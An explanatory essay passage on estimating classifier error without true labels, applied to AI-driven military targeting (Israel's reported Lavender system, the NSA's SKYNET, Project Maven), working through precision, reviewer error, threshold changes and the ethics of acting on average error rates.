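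Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, check only whether accuracy has dropped by more than a set margin since the last labelled test. They train a small model on labelled cases to predict from the classifier's confidence whether the classifier is right, then compare the predictions for old and new data. The result is either "suitable" or "inconclusive". They ran 29,000 experiments on satellite images, online comments and microscope images, whose labels they could hide and then reveal. On the satellite images, the method caught every drop in accuracy of more than 3%. This is encouraging for the kinds of drift in those datasets, such as images from later years or other regions.

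### Estimates from agreement between models

Another approach runs several classifiers on the same cases and counts how often they agree. Suppose two models have error rates e₁ and e₂ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) + e₁ × e₂.

If three models make independent errors, the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown error rates. If every pair agrees on 82% of cases, either each model is wrong 10% of the time or each is wrong 90% of the time. To choose between these solutions, the analyst has to assume that the models do better than chance.

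*Seed Word Selection for Weakly-Supervised Text Classification with Unsupervised Error Estimation* (Jin, Bhatia and Wanvarie, 2021) reviews what different methods for estimating error without true labels require. Some require the base rate, and one requires independent errors. A 2016 method by Platanios and colleagues requires only that more than half of the models are right more often than wrong, and its estimates were usually within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. Jin and colleagues used it to choose the keywords from which a program learned to sort documents. Average accuracy rose from 80.4% to 84.8%, almost as high as with keywords picked by experts (85.1%).

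That result is good for choosing between models but less reassuring for measuring one model's error rate. As with content reviewers, the equations miss shared mistakes. If three models are all wrong on the same 10% of cases, the equations give an error rate of zero. For example, three AI-text detectors that have all learned to associate certain phrases with chatbots will all flag a student who happens to use them.

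### Why none of these works under every kind of drift

No label-free method can be reliable in every situation. Such a method may use old labelled cases, new unlabelled ones, and the outputs of any number of models. All of this data could be identical in two worlds, one where every newly flagged case is truly positive and one where none is. In both worlds, the method would then give the same estimate of the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. An estimate of 70% would be 30 points too low in the first world and 70 points too high in the second, and any other estimate would also be at least 50 points off in one of them.

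Pouget and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee calibrated estimates on new data without assumptions about how the new data differ from the old, citing a 2010 result by Shai Ben-David and colleagues on when learning can carry over from one set of data to another. Deng's proof that past fraud audits can't certify today's error rate works in much the same way.

An assumption is useful because it rules out one of the two worlds. Assuming covariate shift rules out the second if similar cases were mostly positive in the past. The good test results come from datasets where the assumption roughly held, and a company can't tell from unlabelled data whether it holds in its own case.

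Students whose essays are flagged may have had a chatbot write them, or may have read so much chatbot prose that they write that way themselves. The essays could be word for word the same in both cases, so a better detector or a second opinion from another model can't show which happened. Karr and colleagues recommend evidence from outside the text, such as drafts, the revision history and the student's own explanation of the work.

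## Military targeting: what a check of several hundred cases can show

Unlike a student accused of using a chatbot, a man whom an army has marked as a militant usually doesn't know about it, so he can't offer evidence to dispute it. Investigators can still check whether he belongs to an armed group before anyone attacks him. Israeli intelligence staff reportedly did this for several hundred people in Gaza in October 2023, and the army then relied on the result for tens of thousands.

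### The check and the army's denial

*‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They described a program, Lavender, that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then used to find other people with similar features. Anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target for bombing, usually at home.

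About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

In a statement to the *Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies operatives or predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It described the "system" as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

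The part about analysts describes the rules, while the officers described what staff did, so both could be true. The part about the system is harder to reconcile with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the army had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

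The 90% figure has weaker support. Ynetnews repeats it from the *Guardian*, which relied on the same officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. Nobody has published the sample size, the evidence the checkers used or their definition of a correct flag. It is still worth asking what such a check would establish if the officers described it accurately.

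### Taking the 90% at face value

Suppose the sample contained 300 people and 270 of the flags were right. The 95% confidence interval for precision is then about 86% to 93%. If that range applied to all 37,000 people it marked, Lavender wrongly marked between 2,600 and 5,100 of them, with 3,700 as the best estimate. A larger sample would have changed little. With 900 right out of 1,000, the range would be 3,000 to 4,500 people wrongly marked.

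This is the precision of the marks, not the share of the dead who were militants. The officers said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. If a strike killed a marked man and ten members of his household, and 90% of marks were right, only about 8% of the people killed would be operatives. The 37,000 people marked were also not necessarily all bombed. One officer said the mass bombing of junior operatives lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved the lists. Others said it went on longer.

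The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. Applying it to the whole list also requires that the checkers judged those cases correctly and that neither the list nor the war changed in ways that affected precision.

### What the checkers could know

Lavender drew on phone records, social contacts and other surveillance data. If the checkers looked at the same data, they would probably have made some of the same mistakes. For example, the program might flag a civil defence worker who often phones militants, and a checker who saw the same phone records might also find the worker suspicious.

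The estimate of precision depends on how often the checkers were wrong, and it can be adjusted with the same correction for fallible reviewers that platforms can use for deleted posts. If the checkers upheld every correct mark and half of the wrong ones, precision was 80%, and 7,400 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. If they still upheld every correct mark but also 70% of the wrong ones, precision was 67%, and about 12,300 people were wrongly marked. The check could also have understated precision. If the checkers caught every wrong mark but rejected 5% of real operatives for lack of proof, precision was about 95%.

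Some cases must have been impossible to settle within days during a war. Suppose staff could not settle 60 of the 300 and left them out. The 90% would then be 216 correct out of 240, and precision among all 300 could be anywhere from 72% to 92%.

Checking names also misses errors that arise later. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", so the army tracked the wrong person. A checker who confirmed that the original owner belonged to Hamas would have counted that case as correct. If 90% of the names were right and one phone in ten had passed to someone uninvolved, 81% of the men the army was following would be operatives. Sometimes the target wasn't in the house when the bomb fell, which further lowers the share of strikes that killed an operative.

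### What counted as an operative

The check reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, but Lavender was meant to find members of the military wings. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer or ministry clerk could be affiliated without being a fighter. If 30 of the 270 confirmed people were non-fighters, the precision for fighters was 80%, not 90%.

The officers also said that the definition of an operative changed. One called it a "vague boundary" and asked whether it covered former members or people who help Hamas without a salary. B. said that the army at times used a broader definition, and Lavender then marked police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that Lavender's training data had included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. That could make the program more likely to mark people who live and communicate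 as civilians do.

A broader definition of a target can make precision look better while the list gets worse. For example, an army might widen its definition and add 5,000 police officers and civil defence workers to a list of 32,000 people, 90% of them fighters.

| | Correct marks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the broad definition | 33,800 of 37,000 | 91% |
| Judged by the narrow definition | 28,800 of 37,000 | 78% |

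The army's own statement defines a lawful target as a member of an organised armed group or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities. A civil defence worker is normally neither, so the narrow definition is closer to the legal one.

### Lowering the threshold

B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings because commanders constantly pressed for more targets. A random sample of people above the old threshold gives no information about the people a lower threshold adds. This invented example starts with the 15,000 people with the highest ratings.

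| | People added | Operatives among them | Total marked | Precision of the whole list | People wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 15,000 | 90% | 15,000 | 90% | 1,500 |
| Lower | 10,000 | 60% | 25,000 | 78% | 5,500 |
| Lower again | 12,000 | 40% | 37,000 | 66% | 12,700 |

Applying the original 90% to the final list gives an estimate of 3,700 wrongly marked people, but the actual number is more than three times that. A commander might want the lower threshold because it finds 24,300 operatives instead of 13,500, but most of the last 12,000 people added are not operatives.

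Without the figures in the third column, the old sample shows only that the precision of the final list is between 36% and 96%. If a higher rating means a higher chance of being an operative, the people added are on average less likely to be operatives than those already on the list, and the upper limit falls to 90%. The sources don't give the threshold on the day of the check or the number of the 37,000 who were below it.

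The number of real operatives also limits precision. If the two armed groups had 30,000 members between them, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 marks were wrong, and precision was at most 81%, whatever the sample showed.

### Changes during the war

Even with a fixed threshold and definition, the same rating can mean something different a month later. A book by the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 describes how to build a "target machine" that resembles Lavender. It gives changing phones every few months and changing address often as examples of suspicious features. Nearly everyone does both in a war that displaced almost the whole population.

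Suppose that before the war 40% of operatives and 2% of other people had recently changed phones. A recent change is 20 times as common among operatives, so the program should multiply the odds that someone with a new phone is an operative by 20. If the shares during the war are 80% and 60%, it should multiply those odds by only about 1.33. A program that still multiplied by 20 would overstate the odds for everyone with a new phone by a factor of 15. It isn't known whether Lavender used this feature or how often the army retrained the program. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

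The errors may also fall mostly on certain groups. The officers said those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. Suppose 5% of the 37,000 were civil defence workers and 80% of those were wrongly marked. They would account for 1,480 of the 3,700 errors, and the error rate for everyone else would be about 6%. A sample of 300 would include about 15 civil defence workers, 12 of them wrongly marked. The checkers could have spotted this by sorting their results by occupation, but not if the group were much smaller.

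### Checking that the target was a man

After the approval, the officers said, the only check before bombing a junior operative's home was whether the target was male. B. checked each person for about 20 seconds, often by listening to a voice, and felt that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so the army assumed any woman on the list was a mistake.

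The check could catch only women who were marked by mistake. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, of whom 900 were operatives, 90 were other men and 10 were women. Removing the women raises precision from 90% to 91%. All 90 wrongly marked men pass because they are male, like the operatives. The mistakes that the officers described, such as marking a policeman or a target's brother, mostly involved men.

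The army could have used the women on the list to monitor the error rate, because they were known negatives, like essays from before ChatGPT. If the share of women on the list rose from 1% to 3% while the ratio of wrongly marked men to women stayed at nine to one, the share of wrong marks would have risen from 10% to 30%. That ratio is an assumption, but a sudden rise in the number of women would at least have been a warning that the earlier figure of 90% accuracy no longer held. The officers didn't mention anyone keeping such a count.

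One officer defended the brief check by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. Checking each person for an hour would take 100 analysts, working 12 hours a day, about a month. An hour may not be enough to establish the truth, but in that time an analyst could look for evidence that a man was a policeman or that his phone had changed hands.

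### SKYNET and its seven couriers

The Lavender check at least looked at people whom the program had marked, while an earlier American experiment estimated errors without doing so. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) is a set of slides from the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden leaked and the news site The Intercept published in 2015. To find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders, the agency searched the records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan for phones used the way couriers used theirs.

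The NSA had seven phones it believed belonged to couriers. It hid each one in turn, trained a model on the other six and on random Pakistani phones, and tested whether the model could pick out the hidden one. It assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. This is reasonable because couriers are rare, and a courier among the random phones would only make the false-alarm rate look too high.

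The model wrongly flagged 0.18% of 100,000 random phones when the threshold was set so that it missed half of the couriers. After the agency added training data from phone numbers in intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%. Among 55 million phones, these rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms.

*The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016) applies the 0.008% false-alarm rate to Pakistan's whole population and gets 15,000 people. But the model scored only 55 million phones, which would give about 4,400 false alarms. That figure is uncertain because 0.008% of 100,000 phones is only eight, so the confidence interval runs from about 2,200 to 8,700. The miss rate is even less certain. If the model found four of the seven couriers, the share it would find among all couriers could be anywhere from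 25% to 84%.

Precision depends on how many couriers there were, and the slides give no figure.

| Couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4,400 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |

For a precision of 90%, there would have to be almost 80,000 couriers.

George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that precision would be much higher among people already close to known suspects. Suppose such a group has 10,000 phones, 100 of which belong to couriers. At the same error rates, the model flags 50 couriers and about one other person, a precision of 98%. But people who know couriers may also travel like them, and if that raises the false-alarm rate in this group to 1%, precision falls to 34%.

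### Criticism of the experiment and the replies

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the agency's assessment "ridiculously optimistic". He argued that seven couriers are too few to train and test a model, and that the model would miss anyone who behaved differently from them. He also said that the test would be worthless if the agency had trained and tested on the same records. The slides show that the agency avoided this with the couriers by leaving each one out of training when it was tested. It is unclear whether the random phones used to count false alarms were also in the training data. If they were, the model could have memorised them as innocent, and the 0.008% false alarm rate would be too low. Ball was milder when he spoke to SC Magazine. He called the algorithm good, but said that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative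 and that the validation was inadequate.

The agency also checked how many of the highest-scoring phones were already "tasked", meaning it had selected them for surveillance. Six of the top 100 were, compared with an expected 0.13 in a random 100. This is much better than chance, but "tasked" is a proxy label for whom the agency suspected. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the top scorer was one the agency attributed to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A journalist who travels to interview militants can have a courier's travel pattern, and if the agency was already watching him, he would count as a success in this test.

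Defenders of the programme replied that the slides describe preliminary work. According to the last slide, "much remains" to be done, and none of the slides show that a score led to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of the *Guardian* questioned whether and how the agency used the results for targeting, and suggests that such tools were more likely one source among several. The death toll supports the defenders. Grothoff and Porup cite estimates that drone strikes killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan from 2004 onwards, so the United States can't have bombed everyone on a list with 99,000 false alarms. They admit that they don't know what happened to the people the model flagged. The slides are therefore good evidence that the model had low precision across the whole population, but not that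 it killed thousands of people.

### Evidence after a strike

If nobody checked a flag properly before a strike, investigators can try to do so afterwards. Shabibi (2026) attempted this in *Maven's dawn* for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and other images. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and The Intercept carried out the analysis jointly. The US military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for alleged US strikes.

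| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes, 153 compared with 64. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. If 9 of the 64 strikes and 31 of the 153 harmed civilians, the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by six percentage points (95% confidence interval −5 to +17), so that increase could be due to chance.

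The rules for strikes also changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner told Democracy Now! that commanders had needed near certainty that they would not harm civilians, but afterwards needed only reasonable certainty. Officers further down the chain of command could also approve strikes. Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the same figures can't show that AI increased harm. Which strikes used Maven remains classified.

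Even a complete record of civilian deaths wouldn't give the precision of the flags, because a strike on a correctly flagged man can kill a neighbour, and the death of a wrongly flagged man may never be recorded as civilian harm if everyone assumes that he was a fighter. A flag may also be correct when the decision based on it is wrong. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. A commander ordered an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, an olive press worker named Barakat, who says that they were on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as an enemy vehicle.

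Official counts of civilian deaths can be much lower than those of outside groups. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that Airwars had counted 71 to 139 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, while the US military had counted two. One possible reason is how the military classifies the dead. The Intercept (2019) reports that the military had labelled people terrorists because of "circumstantial factors" it didn't explain.

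Counting everyone targeted as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise can make flags look accurate. Suppose that of 100 men whom an army targeted and killed, investigators can show that 20 were fighters and 10 were not, and can't settle the other 70. Under this practice, the army would report a precision of 90%, but the evidence supports only a range of 20% to 90%.

Careful reviews can still establish whether civilians died, but they don't cover how the military chose the target. In August 2026, Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reported that the US had officially acknowledged civilian deaths in Yemen from the year before. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes hundreds of US assessments, none of which had examined the targeting technology.

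That investigation concerned Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. An American official said at the time that AI had helped identify the targets of that night's strikes. The military later sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. Asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication it had been used, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether al-Rawi's death was connected to the AI-assisted strikes.

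To measure precision after the fact, a military would have to record which flag led to each strike, save the evidence as it stood then, and have outsiders investigate a random sample of strikes. Investigating only strikes that draw complaints would cause the same problem as counting only appeals. Less information about US strikes in Somalia is now public. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025 and has announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026.

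### Acting on an average

People disagree about whether 90% precision, even if Lavender maintained it throughout, justified bombing any particular man. One officer described the army's reasoning as "you know that statistically it's fine. So you go for it."

The best argument for relying on the average is that every method of choosing targets makes mistakes. Just Security sees no particular reason for the laws of war to treat a program differently from an informant, who can also be wrong. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. If analysts under that strain were right 80% of the time, a program that was right 90% of the time would make half as many mistakes on a list of the same length. But nobody has reported the analysts' error rate, and the list grew. Before the war, officers investigated each human target individually, and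 there were only a few dozen. Even if half of 50 such targets were mistakes, that would be 25 people, compared with 3,700 on a list of 37,000 that was 90% correct.

Ball objects that condemning someone to death normally requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which a probability score near the threshold can't provide. That is the standard for criminal trials, not for attacks on enemy soldiers. The rule in war concerns doubt about who is a civilian. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual rejected that presumption in the wording that Just Security quotes, but a 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither rule expresses the level of doubt as a percentage.

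The acceptable chance of error depends on how bad a wrongful killing is compared with the benefit of killing an operative. If the harm is H and the benefit is B, and p is the chance that the man is an operative, a strike does more good than harm only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

At p = 90%, the strike passes this test if a wrongful death is less than nine times as bad as killing an operative is useful. At 40%, it passes only if a wrongful death is less than two thirds as bad as killing an operative is useful. The officers said that junior operatives had little military importance, which makes B small, and the formula leaves out harm to the family in the house. The test also has to use the probability that the particular man targeted is an operative. In the threshold example, the list has a precision of 66%, but that can't justify a strike on any of the last 12,000 people, who each have a 40%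 chance of being an operative.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a related puzzle about legal proof in 1977, in which 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Any one spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, yet most people think it would be wrong to hold a randomly chosen spectator liable. One explanation is that the evidence would be the same if that spectator had paid. Lavender's ratings are stronger evidence because they depend on what each person did. But an innocent civil defence worker whose calls look like a militant's would be rated just as high, and a more accurate average wouldn't change that. Only information that distinguishes the two men would help, such as an employment record or a recent sighting.

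The Israeli army's statement says that its procedures require an individual assessment of each target, so the army and its critics agree that relying on the average error rate isn't enough. They disagree about whether officers followed the procedures. The army could provide evidence by releasing how long analysts spent on each file and what share of names they rejected. If analysts rejected almost none of the names on a list where one in ten was believed to be wrong, their checks were not effective.
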